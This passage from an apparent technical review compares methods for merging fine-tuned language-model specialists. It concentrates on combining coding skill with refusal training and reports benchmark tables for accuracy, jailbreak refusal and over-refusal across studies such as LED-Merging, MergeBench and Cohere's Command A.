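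Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues isolated this effect in *Learning Not to Interfere* (2026), using eight specialised image models. They kept the model for house-number digits at full strength and gradually added the other seven models' task vectors. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%, even though every change it had learned was still in the weights.

When vectors differ in length, Yoshida and colleagues advise shrinking the longer one. Their specialists kept most of their accuracy when the vectors were moderately shortened, but tripling a vector's length made the model worse than the original CLIP on all eight tasks. After shrinking a vector, their method briefly trains the specialist to reproduce its original outputs on unlabelled examples. This brought the merges back to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES. *Task Alignment* (2026), which also covers vision models, proposes a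 simpler baseline that rescales every vector to the length of the shortest and then averages them. In its experiments, adding one troublesome task made merging worse and completely reversed the ranking of the merging methods, so a method that works best on evenly sized vectors may be a poor choice for uneven ones.

Hidden properties other than size also matter. Yoshida and colleagues trained specialists with label smoothing, a common technique that makes a model's predictions less confident. The specialists were as accurate as before, but merging them by task arithmetic gave only 51.0%. An ordinary training choice can therefore spoil a merge without visibly harming the specialist.

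### A refusal specialist against a harm-grading specialist

In July 2026, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, examined interference between two safety skills. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, Google's aligned model with about a billion weights. They trained a grading specialist to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from a collection called CARES. They trained a refusal specialist on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection for teaching models to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past refusals. Both runs changed all the weights and used the same training settings. The team then merged the specialists in four ways, always with equal weights of 0.5:

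| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge kept most of the refusal skill and lost most or all of the grading skill. For refusals alone, the plain average was a reasonable trade. Compared with the refusal specialist, its refusal rate on jailbreaks was 6.9 points lower, and its answer rate on harmless requests was 7.2 points higher. But no merge reached 13% accuracy on grading, where guessing among the four grades would score about 25%.

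The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal overall, with a cosine of 0.011, but they differed greatly in length. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector (0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35). Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal specialist's 29 times larger training set. Where the specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal specialist's direction prevailed in 73.5% of cases. Song and Zheng recommend TIES for merging models aligned to conflicting values because it preserves the dominant signal at each weight. Here the dominant signal was refusal, and TIES left grading at 0.6%.

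To separate the size of the vector from the amount of data, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges:

| Model | Grades correct, full data | Grades correct, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 0.4% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% |
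| SLERP | 12.9% | 10.5% | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |

The rerun supports the size explanation only in part. Training on less data cut the share of the refusal vector's entries above 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. The plain average then kept 76% of the specialist's refusal rate, down from 92%. Under DARE with TIES, most of the refusals disappeared and grading partly recovered. But if size explained everything, grading should also have recovered under the other three methods, and it got slightly worse. The retrained specialist was also a weaker refuser before merging, so its smaller vector may not be the only reason its refusals faded. Merging the full-data specialists after scaling their vectors to equal lengths, as Choudhary and colleagues suggest, would be a cleaner test.

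Alternatively, halving the grading vector may have destroyed the skill by itself. The starting model scored 0.3%, far below guessing, so the measure probably depends largely on whether a model gives a grade at all. Half of an already small change may not be enough to move the model away from its usual style of answer. Adding half of the grading vector to the starting model, without the refusal vector, would test this. The two skills also conflict on harmful prompts, because a model that refuses a prompt hasn't graded it. Coding and refusal should conflict less, since most coding requests don't call for a refusal.

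Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network by searching for a minimal set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that each model needed for its task. The grading specialist needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal specialist 63, with 46 in common. In the plain average, 82% of the heads that only the refusal specialist needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the grading specialist needed. All the merges kept about half or more of the grading specialist's heads but still couldn't grade, because the merged weights in those heads no longer worked for grading. Checking which components survive a merge therefore won't show whether a skill has survived.

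This result comes from one pair of specialists on one small model, and the fixed equal weights are a serious limitation. When one vector is four times as long as the other, equal weights disadvantage the skill with the shorter vector. A higher coefficient for grading and a lower one for refusal might have preserved more of both skills.

### Shared instruction-following changes

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, blame part of the damage on changes that the specialists have in common. The problem is easiest to see if a developer measures both task vectors from the plain pretrained model, before any alignment. Call the change from instruction training u, and the changes specific to each skill a and b. The two vectors are u + a and u + b, and adding them gives

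$$2u + a + b$$

If both task vectors contain the same instruction-following change, adding them to the base model applies that change twice. Halving both vectors fixes this but also halves the skill-specific changes. Computing each vector by subtracting the aligned model's weights from the fine-tuned model's should remove the shared change entirely, but Chen and colleagues argue that even these task vectors still mix instruction-following changes with the skill itself.

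Their method, LATA, tries to weaken the shared part layer by layer. It first subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's to get an instruction vector. In each layer, it computes the cosine between this vector and the specialist's whole change from the pretrained model. It ranks the layers and multiplies the task vector by a weight that runs from near 0 in the most similar layer to 1 in the least similar. Chen and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both based on Gemma-2-9B:

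| Method | λ | Mathematics problems correct | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.5 | 83.5% | 64.6% |
| LATA | 0.5 | 84.6% | 65.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 1.0 | 72.5% | 57.9% |
| LATA | 1.0 | 83.2% | 62.8% |

LATA has a large advantage over task arithmetic at λ = 1, but its weights average about one half, so it adds roughly as much as task arithmetic does at λ = 0.5 and scores about the same as task arithmetic at that setting. When both methods use λ = 0.5, LATA leads in coding by 1.2 points, or two problems out of 164. On Llama-3-8B, LATA raised mathematics from 66.6% to 74.9% but cut pass@1 from 34.2% to 24.4%.

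A high similarity may only mean that fine-tuning changed that layer very little. A specialist's whole change is the instruction vector plus the task vector, so it closely resembles the instruction vector in any layer where the task vector is small. The evidence for duplicated instruction-following changes is therefore weaker than the evidence for unequal size.

LATA could also be risky for a refusal specialist, because alignment training usually teaches refusals and instruction following together. Chen and colleagues tested the reverse case, combining a coding vector with one from a model whose refusals had been removed, at λ = 1. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.85 with task arithmetic and 2.57 with LATA. LATA transferred less of the unsafe behaviour, but it might also weaken a refusal vector in the same way.

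### Distance from the starting model

The broadest comparison of methods, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), suggests that merging cautiously matters more than using a sophisticated method. It tested six methods on four Llama and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion weights. For each model, the researchers took twelve public fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of two to twelve, and ran the results on sixteen benchmarks. The pools were deliberately mixed, and the one for Llama-3.2-3B included a version fine-tuned for coding, another for safety, and a third with its refusals removed.

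Three of the methods (TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting) break each layer's change into its main directions and adjust them separately. The figures below are average changes in accuracy relative to the starting model:

| Method | 2 models merged | 4 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02% | +0.50% | +1.02% |
| TIES | +0.11% | +0.14% | +0.13% |
| Model Stock | +0.02% | +0.06% | +0.13% |
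| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52% | −2.55% | +1.07% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41% | −1.75% | −2.36% |
| Iso-C | −0.47% | −1.23% | −5.36% |

Only task arithmetic reliably gave noticeable gains. With six or more versions, it beat the starting model in every combination tested, though by only about 1%. With two versions, the usual number for a code-and-refusal merge, it beat the starting model in 49% of cases.

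Hitit and colleagues also measured how far each merge had moved from the starting weights. Task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock generally stayed within a distance of 50. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, the methods that lost accuracy, often moved 100 to 300, and further on the larger models. The team ran task arithmetic with a MergeKit setting that divides the weighted sum of the task vectors by the sum of their coefficients, which made it a form of averaging. They explain that unrelated changes cancel in an average and leave a very small update. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. TIES was also unlikely to help or harm much, because they ran it with λ = 0.1.

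The study doesn't show that task arithmetic is the best way to combine a coding model with a refusal model, because it mainly tested whether merging improves general ability, and its benchmarks don't measure written code or refusals. In a separate test, a merge of mathematics and medical specialists performed almost as well in each field as merges made for that field alone. This test is closer to combining two specialists with distinct jobs, and its result is more encouraging.

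### Predicting and repairing a collapse

If distance and disagreement cause the damage, a developer should be able to spot a bad merge before building it. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, proposed a score for this in October 2026. For K specialists, they define interference at each weight as the average squared change minus the square of the average change:

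$$I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k^2 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k\right)^2$$

This is the variance of the changes. For weight 1 in the four-weight example, where the changes are 0.4 and −0.6, it is 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25. For weight 4, where only the refusal specialist made a change, it is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. Lee and colleagues usually scale the task vectors to equal lengths first, then average the interference over the weights to get $\bar I$. The score is

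$$c\,\sqrt{\bar I / K}$$

where c is the number that multiplies the averaged task vector. The formula treats the specialists' disagreements as random noise. Averaging K specialists divides the variance of the noise by K, and the coefficient c then scales what remains.

Lee and colleagues computed the score for 22 merges from four model families. Seven merges collapsed, ending far below the starting model on general benchmarks, and the other fifteen did no harm. A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges. They had chosen the score and threshold before evaluating fourteen of the merges, and they correctly predicted the outcome of twelve of those.

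They also tested the score by training two specialists from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and one on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the pair merged harmlessly. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. This improved both specialists in their own fields but made them worse candidates for merging. The score crossed the threshold, and the merged model fell 20.3 points below the starting model.

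The interference score's success is only weak evidence that disagreement between specialists harms merges, because the total size of the changes separated good merges from bad ones about as well. Sign conflict was higher in the harmless merges, the opposite of what disagreement would predict. The result for size seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found no significant link between size and loss, but the two studies cover very different ranges. Cao and colleagues merged lightly trained specialists in pairs, while Lee and colleagues' scores ran from 0.000002 to 0.005. Size may matter much more once specialists have drifted far apart than it does among small fine-tunes.

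A merge with a low score can still perform badly. Merging a Qwen2.5 coding model with its own instruction-trained version produced a score of one tenth of the threshold, yet the merged model averaged 39.3% on the benchmarks, against 68.1% for the starting model. A mathematics and finance merge also scored below the threshold, and its average fell to 37.0%. In both merges, very little of the interference came from opposite signs.

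For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues offer a repair method called PRISM. It averages the task vectors first, then reduces every averaged change towards zero by a fixed amount in each layer, removing any change smaller than that amount:

$$\tilde\delta = \text{sgn}(\bar\delta)\,\max(0,\ |\bar\delta| - t), \qquad t = \sqrt{2\,\bar I_{\text{layer}} \ln n}$$

Here n is the number of merged weights in the layer. With 200 million weights, t is about six times the typical disagreement between specialists, so very few changes survive. If the threshold would keep less than 0.1% of the changes, a minimum keep rate retains 0.1%. If less than a tenth of the interference comes from opposite signs, PRISM leaves the average unchanged, because it assumes that one specialist's unopposed changes may be useful. It therefore did not repair either of the missed collapses.

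The main test merged mathematics and coding specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Average of six general tests | Hard mathematics (MATH-500) | pass@1 (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 61.5% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Coding specialist | 64.8% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.5% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| PRISM | 67.8% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

PRISM prevents the collapse, but it is less clear that it combines the skills, since it scored lower on hard mathematics than either specialist. Its update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average, so the merged model stayed very close to the starting model, which scored 68.0% on the general tests. Shrinking the plain average to the same length also prevented the collapse. In a separate coding evaluation, PRISM scored 65.9% on HumanEval, against 62.8% for the starting model and 62.2% for the shrunken average, so it kept a little of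 the coding specialist's gain. Lee and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they warn that removing weight changes could erase fragile safety training.

### Damage that overall scores can miss

Merging models can make parts of their output repetitive or incoherent, a problem called text degeneration, even when overall performance appears to improve. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which studied merges meant to bring models closer to human preferences. They used sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three methods: task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES. Some merges interpolated between models, and others extrapolated along the line beyond one of them.

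Lee and colleagues found a related gap between kinds of test. One variant of their repair removed small changes but left the rest at full size. Compared with PRISM, it scored 1.4 points lower on average over five multiple-choice tests, but 19.2 points lower on mathematics problems with written solutions and up to 28.6 points lower on HumanEval. Choosing among four answers is much easier than writing a long program, where one bad line can break everything after it. A developer should therefore judge a merged coder on complete programs and read some of its ordinary answers and refusals in full.

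### Adapting specialists before the merge

Ramesh and colleagues try to remove the cause of interference before merging, by training each specialist to leave other tasks alone. On its own task, an adapted specialist should give the same output as the original specialist. On every other task, it should behave like the starting model. For specialist i, they adjust the task vector τ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}\, D\big(f(x;\theta_i),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{start}}+\tau)\big) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_j}\, D\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{start}}),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{start}}+\tau)\big)$$

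Here N is the number of specialists, $P_i$ is the set of inputs for task i, f gives the model's output probabilities, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first term protects the skill and the second limits side effects. The balance between the two terms, μ, is set to 1. Developers can then merge the adapted vectors with any method.

In the experiment with house-number digits, adding adapted vectors from the other seven tasks reduced accuracy only to 94.9%, where the original vectors had reduced it to 41.0%. For language models, Ramesh and colleagues merged five specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides task arithmetic, they tried AdaMerging, which learns merge coefficients that make the model's predictions more confident:

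| Model | Instruction following | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist on its own task | 60.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 46.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 48.8 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 45.8 |
| Task arithmetic, adapted | 55.1 | 61.4 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 44.9 |
| AdaMerging | 18.1 | 57.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 42.1 |
| AdaMerging, adapted | 60.1 | 61.4 | 83.4 | 93.7 | 45.9 |

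The ordinary merges preserved coding and safety well but badly damaged instruction following. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that merging disturbs general instruction-following ability, though it doesn't show that duplicated changes are the reason. Adaptation repaired most of that damage, but not every score improved. With task arithmetic on Gemma-2-9B, it raised the average from 69.1 to 71.9 while lowering the safety score from 93.4 to 91.7.

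If the other tasks include harmful requests, the second term trains a coding specialist built from an aligned model to answer them as that starting model would, which should restore some of the refusals that code training removed. The quality of the examples limits this protection. The method also loses one advantage of merging, because each specialist's developer now needs sample inputs from the other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues used the benchmarks' own test prompts without the answers, which may have inflated the language results. In their image experiments, inputs from the training sets worked just as well.

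## What happens when a coding model is merged with a safety-aligned model

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged a coding specialist with an aligned model in several ways, then measured how well each merge wrote code and how often it answered harmful requests. Both models descend from Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The aligned model is Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the coding specialist is a public fine-tune called Replete-Coder. The paper used Llama-3-8B as the starting model, so the aligned model's task vector contains all of its instruction training as well as its refusals.

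### Results for one pair of models

The two safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, each give the model a fixed list of harmful requests. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and HumanEvalPack extends the HumanEval problems to tasks such as repairing code. Earlier sections describe most of the merging methods. The exceptions are LED, which Ma and colleagues propose, and Model Breadcrumbs, which removes the very largest and the smallest entries of each task vector before adding the rest.

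| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | pass@1, MBPP | pass@1, HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 21.50% | 18.67% | 1.00% | 3.65% |
| Coding specialist | 61.25% | 90.40% | 33.60% | 42.68% |
| Task arithmetic | 38.00% | 31.11% | 37.80% | 18.90% |
| TIES | 45.00% | 46.44% | 41.60% | 33.53% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 39.50% | 36.89% | 53.40% | 36.58% |
| Model Stock | 17.25% | 12.67% | 47.00% | 39.02% |
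| LED | 14.75% | 10.22% | 47.20% | 37.80% |

The midpoint between the two source models' scores is an attack success rate of 41.4% on HarmBench and a pass@1 of 23.2% on HumanEvalPack. The task arithmetic merge scored close to this midpoint. The TIES merge kept much more of the coding skill but answered more harmful requests. The Model Stock and LED merges did far better than the midpoint on both measures, answering fewer harmful requests than the aligned model and keeping about 90% of the coding specialist's HumanEvalPack score.

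Adding a mathematics specialist made the merge harder. Task arithmetic's HumanEvalPack score halved to 9.15%, while LED and Model Stock both scored 36.59%. Attack success rates on HarmBench rose to 20.75% for LED and 23.25% for Model Stock, close to the aligned model's rate.

### How LED chooses which weights to change

Ma and colleagues argue that methods such as TIES select the wrong weights because they judge importance by how much each weight changed during fine-tuning, although a small change may matter more than a large one. Their method, LED, is named for its three steps of location, election and disjoint merging. It uses gradients to estimate importance, then keeps the specialists' changes separate.

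**Location.** For each specialist, the developer needs a set of example questions x with answers y from its field. The loss is $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is low when the model finds the right answer probable. The importance of each weight is

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|$$

The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the loss changes when a weight moves slightly. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. LED computes these scores on the same examples for both the specialist and the starting model. It keeps the top-scoring fraction r of the weights in each model, which gives the sets $N_i$ for specialist i and $N_{\text{start}}$ for the starting model.

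**Election.** A weight qualifies only if it is important in both models:

$$T_i = N_i \cap N_{\text{start}}$$

**Disjoint merging.** If a weight qualifies for both specialists, LED drops it from both sets. For code and refusal, this leaves

$$D_{\text{code}} = T_{\text{code}} \setminus T_{\text{refusal}} \qquad D_{\text{refusal}} = T_{\text{refusal}} \setminus T_{\text{code}}$$

The merged model is then

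$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \lambda_{\text{code}}\,(m_{\text{code}} \odot \tau_{\text{code}}) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,(m_{\text{refusal}} \odot \tau_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each mask m has a one for every weight in the matching set D and a zero elsewhere.

In the four-weight example, suppose weights 1 and 3 qualify for code and weights 1 and 4 for refusal. Weight 1 qualifies for both, so it keeps its starting value. With both coefficients set to 1, the merged change is (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5). TIES would have given weight 1 the full refusal change of −0.6.

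The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from this description. It removes overlaps only within strict subsets of the specialists, so with two specialists it would remove nothing. The experiments suggest that the formula contains a mistake, because switching this step off greatly changed the result of merging two models.

### Testing the three steps

Ma and colleagues tested the steps by merging an aligned Mistral-7B model with a model specialised in mathematics. They didn't repeat the test with a coding model.

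| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | School mathematics correct (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 54.75% | 50.19% |
| Mathematics specialist | 46.00% | 75.36% |
| LED, all three steps | 16.00% | 50.34% |
| LED, weights important in the starting model only | 35.25% | 50.64% |
| LED, weights important in the specialist only | 58.00% | 54.13% |
| LED, overlaps kept | 63.00% | 72.93% |

Requiring importance in both models clearly improved safety with little loss in mathematics. Dropping the overlaps cut harmful answers by 47 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by almost 23 points. The finished merge solved no more school mathematics problems than the aligned model alone, although it did better on a harder mathematics test (14.20% against 9.74%).

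Ma and colleagues claim that LED preserves 95% of a model's usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. When they merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its mathematics specialist, the two source models scored 81.05% and 79.00% on GSM8K, but the LED merge scored 49.89%. Every other merge of that pair also lost at least 19 points or failed to give usable answers. The coding merge preserved performance far better, so a method that works for one skill may not work for another.

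The choice of fractions r also involves a trade-off between safety and accuracy. With Mistral, keeping only 10% of the weights for the aligned model lowered the attack success rate to 7.75% and accuracy to 42.38%. Larger fractions raised accuracy to 53.68% but also raised the attack success rate above 25%. Ma and colleagues searched for the best settings for both LED and the competing methods, and they don't describe using separate prompts for that search. The reported scores may therefore be a little better than they would be on new requests.

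### Model Stock comes close without selecting weights

The coding result is weak evidence for LED's three steps, because Model Stock nearly matched it without using any of them. LED gave harmful answers to ten fewer of HarmBench's 400 requests than Model Stock did. It solved one more of the 500 MBPP exercises and two fewer of the 164 HumanEvalPack problems. Each HarmBench rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a single comparison of this size can't establish which method is better.

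A simpler explanation is that both methods change the starting model less than the other methods do. With two specialists, Model Stock amounts to task arithmetic with a coefficient below 0.5 in each layer. Ma and colleagues tried only coefficients from 0.5 to 1 for task arithmetic and TIES, so they didn't test either method with a step as short as Model Stock's. LED leaves many weights untouched, which probably has a similar effect. Running task arithmetic at 0.2 or 0.3 would test this explanation with little compute. The explanation would also fit the finding of Hitit and colleagues that merges tend to go wrong when they move too far from the starting weights.

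Model Stock's success is still a surprise, since its formula discards whatever two specialists don't share. Here the specialists probably share a good deal, because both learned to follow instructions from the same pretrained model. The method is less dependable than this one result suggests. When Ma and colleagues merged two models based on Llama-2-13B, Model Stock produced a model that could no longer follow instructions:

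| Model (Llama-2-13B) | Attack success, HarmBench | pass@1, MBPP | pass@1, HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model | 28.25% | 31.40% | 26.22% |
| Coding specialist | 15.50% | 22.82% | 22.56% |
| Task arithmetic | 37.00% | 33.20% | 31.09% |
| TIES | 37.00% | 33.00% | 28.66% |
| Model Stock | Unusable answers | 14.00% | 14.02% |
| LED | 14.75% | 33.80% | 15.85% |

LED was again the safest merge, but its HumanEvalPack score was only about half that of task arithmetic. The pair is odd because the "coding specialist" was both safer and worse at coding than the chat model. Task arithmetic and TIES still produced merges that answered more harmful requests than either source model. Merging two fairly safe models can evidently produce a less safe one, so safety tests need to cover the merged model as well as the specialists.

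### Some of the coding gain may be a matter of answer format

All five Llama-3-8B merges scored higher on MBPP than the coding specialist, although the other source model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored only 1%. This would be very strange if MBPP measured only coding skill. It makes more sense if Llama-3-8B-Instruct could solve many of the exercises but gave its answers in a form the automatic checker couldn't run, for instance with explanations around the code.

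An independent result supports this reading. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) lists a score of 72.8% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP+, a stricter version of the test. The two models and test set-ups differ, but a jump from 1% to 72.8% is far too large to come from one model update. The merges may therefore have combined the aligned model's existing Python ability with the coding specialist's tendency to output clean code.

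A merge that mainly changes how the aligned model formats its answers is useful to a developer, but it gives a misleading picture of how much coding skill it transferred. All five merges scored below the coding specialist on HumanEvalPack. The aligned model's 3.65% on that test is suspiciously low, so the true size of the loss is uncertain. Before merging, a developer should check the aligned model's coding ability with a prompt and a checker that suit its usual style of answer. If it already codes well, a short instruction about format might achieve much of what the merge does.

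### What the safety scores leave out

LED's attack success rate was lower than the aligned model's. The merge may have strengthened the refusals, or it may have made the model refuse too much in general. Ma and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The high coding scores rule out a model that refuses everything, but ordinary programming exercises contain few of the phrases that provoke over-refusal. A request to write a port scanner for one's own network would be a better test.

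A broken model can also look safe, because a model that can't answer anything won't answer a harmful request either. Ma and colleagues found that some merges repeated their instruction template or the same phrase again and again, and they left out the safety scores of the worst cases for this reason. They ran HarmBench and SORRY-Bench as static tests, with the same prompts for every model, and warn that a deployed merge would need further safeguards against adaptive attacks.

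### Merging code and safety with three other skills

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled set of specialists. The study fine-tuned eight starting models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion weights, separately for code, safety, mathematics, instruction following and languages. All specialists within a size range used the same basic training settings. The coding specialists trained on 110,000 programming examples, and the safety specialists on about 348,000 examples from two collections of harmful and harmless requests. The study then merged the five specialists made from each starting model.

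Their main score is the average share of specialist performance that the merge keeps:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\text{score of the merge on skill } i}{\text{score of specialist } i \text{ on skill } i}$$

An average of this kind can hide a large loss in safety. A merge that kept 60% of the safety score and 100% of the other four scores would average 92%.

Tung, Kim and colleagues report separate scores for code and safety in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (August 2026). They merged three of He and colleagues' sets of specialists with seven methods, then applied their own repair, SigMerge. Besides the methods already discussed, they used Fisher merging and RegMean. Fisher merging averages the specialists' values for each weight, giving more influence to specialists whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. RegMean chooses each layer's weights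 so that the layer's outputs stay close to those of the specialists on sample inputs.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The coding score averages two programming tests. The safety score combines three tests of refusing harmful requests with XSTest, which also penalises refusing harmless ones. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Coding | Coding after SigMerge | Safety | Safety after SigMerge |
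|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.1 | 62.1 | 80.3 | 88.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 27.9 | 49.4 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| TIES | 56.1 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 86.0 |
| DARE | 44.5 | 57.5 | 78.9 | 86.5 |
| DARE with TIES | 56.4 | 61.5 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| Fisher merging | 59.1 | 63.5 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| RegMean | 57.5 | 62.6 | 79.5 | 87.3 |

On this set, Fisher merging was best for both skills and task arithmetic was worst for both, so the difference between methods was not simply a trade-off between the two skills. Across all three sets, the merges fell short of the best specialist by an average of 9.5 points in coding and 16.8 points in safety. The shortfall was largest in instruction following, at 23 points. A developer who tests only a merged model's coding could therefore miss a larger loss in safety or instruction following.

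### How SigMerge restores lost skills

SigMerge starts from a finished merge and adds back some of each specialist's changes. It first sets the share of weights to alter in each layer, based on how much the specialists differ there in their internal signals, the directions of their task vectors and the signs of individual changes. This share can be as high as 45% in the layer where the specialists differ least and as low as 10% in the layer where they differ most.

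SigMerge then divides this allowance among the skills according to what the merge lost. If $g_d$ is the gap between the best specialist and the merge on skill d, and $C_i$ is the allowance for layer i, the share of that layer's weights given to skill d is

$$B_{i,d} = C_i\,\frac{g_d}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Suppose the allowance is 30%, and the merge is 10 points behind in coding, 20 points behind in safety and level on everything else. Coding gets 10% of the layer's weights and safety gets 20%. SigMerge starts with the skill that has the larger gap, here safety, and selects the weights that the safety specialist changed most. It then selects the coding weights from the rest, so no weight goes to both. It adds 0.6 times the relevant specialist's change to each selected weight.

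The repair raised the average score over the five skills in all 21 combinations of method and starting model. It recovered about 74% of the lost coding performance and 56% of the lost safety performance. When Tung and colleagues gave each skill the same number of weights but chose them at random, only about a fifth of the overall gain remained. This supports the idea, also behind LED, that the choice of weights matters. The best way to choose them remains unsettled, since SigMerge selects the largest changes but Ma and colleagues regard size as a poor guide.

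SigMerge's advantage over the best existing methods was smaller. On the 8-billion-weight model, CABS, which also keeps the specialists' changes on separate weights, scored 62.2 for coding and 87.9 for safety. Only the SigMerge repair of Fisher merging beat CABS on the five-skill average.

The repair also has an advantage on these tests because Tung and colleagues estimated each skill's gap from one part of the benchmarks and scored the result on the rest. The two parts shared no questions, but the questions came from the same sources, so the safety gains may be smaller for harmful requests of a different kind.

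### Command A: merging in a commercial model

Cohere used merging to build Command A, a model with 111 billion weights for business customers. It first trained a general instruction-following model, then trained six specialists from it in code, safety, mathematics, languages, answering from retrieved documents, and long texts. Cohere merged these six and trained six new specialists from the result, this time with preference data or automatic rewards, such as those for passing unit tests. It merged those too, then trained the merged model further.

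To reduce both unsafe answers and over-refusal, Cohere split the safety specialist's training data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, including harmless ones worded like harmful ones. In the preference stage, the specialist learned to refuse by imitating examples and to be helpful from pairs of better and worse answers. Cohere found that imitation made the model safe more efficiently, while preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal.

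Cohere merged its models using weighted averages. It also tried SLERP and task vectors, but neither brought a significant improvement. Staff chose the weights by hand, giving a specialist more weight when the merged model did poorly in that specialist's field, then trying small variations around the best candidate. Raising a specialist's weight usually helped in its own field, but the damage to other fields was much harder to predict. This makes it difficult to set the balance between code and refusals with a single number.

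Cohere also built merges that left out one specialist at a time. If another skill improved when a specialist was absent, the two were interfering with each other. Small differences in style or formatting could cause this interference, which fits the suspicion that answer format affected the MBPP scores of the Llama merges. To address this, Cohere added a little data from the other fields to each specialist's training. It concluded that consistency among the specialists mattered more than making each one as strong as possible.

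A comparison of the coding specialist with the finished model gives some idea of what survived:

| Test | Coding specialist | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Python exercises (MBPP+) | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval in six languages | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| Harder Python tasks (BigCodeBench) | 47.4% | 45.4% |
| Writing COBOL | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| Translating COBOL to Python | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Database queries (Spider, development set) | 85.5% | 79.5% |
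| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.4% | 26.8% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 8.9% | 14.7% |

The finished model kept nearly all of the specialist's skill on common Python tasks. It lost more in COBOL, an old business language, and on one set of database queries. It beat the specialist on bug fixing and code editing, perhaps because those tasks also depend on following instructions and reading long files. Averaging all the coding tests would hide these differences, so a developer who needs something unusual, such as COBOL, has to test it separately.

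Cohere trained the model further after the second merge, so these differences aren't the effect of merging alone. It first trained the model on the best of four answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model trained on human preferences. It then alternated reinforcement learning on new answers with training on fixed pairs of good and bad ones. One purpose of this further training was to repair faults that merging had introduced.

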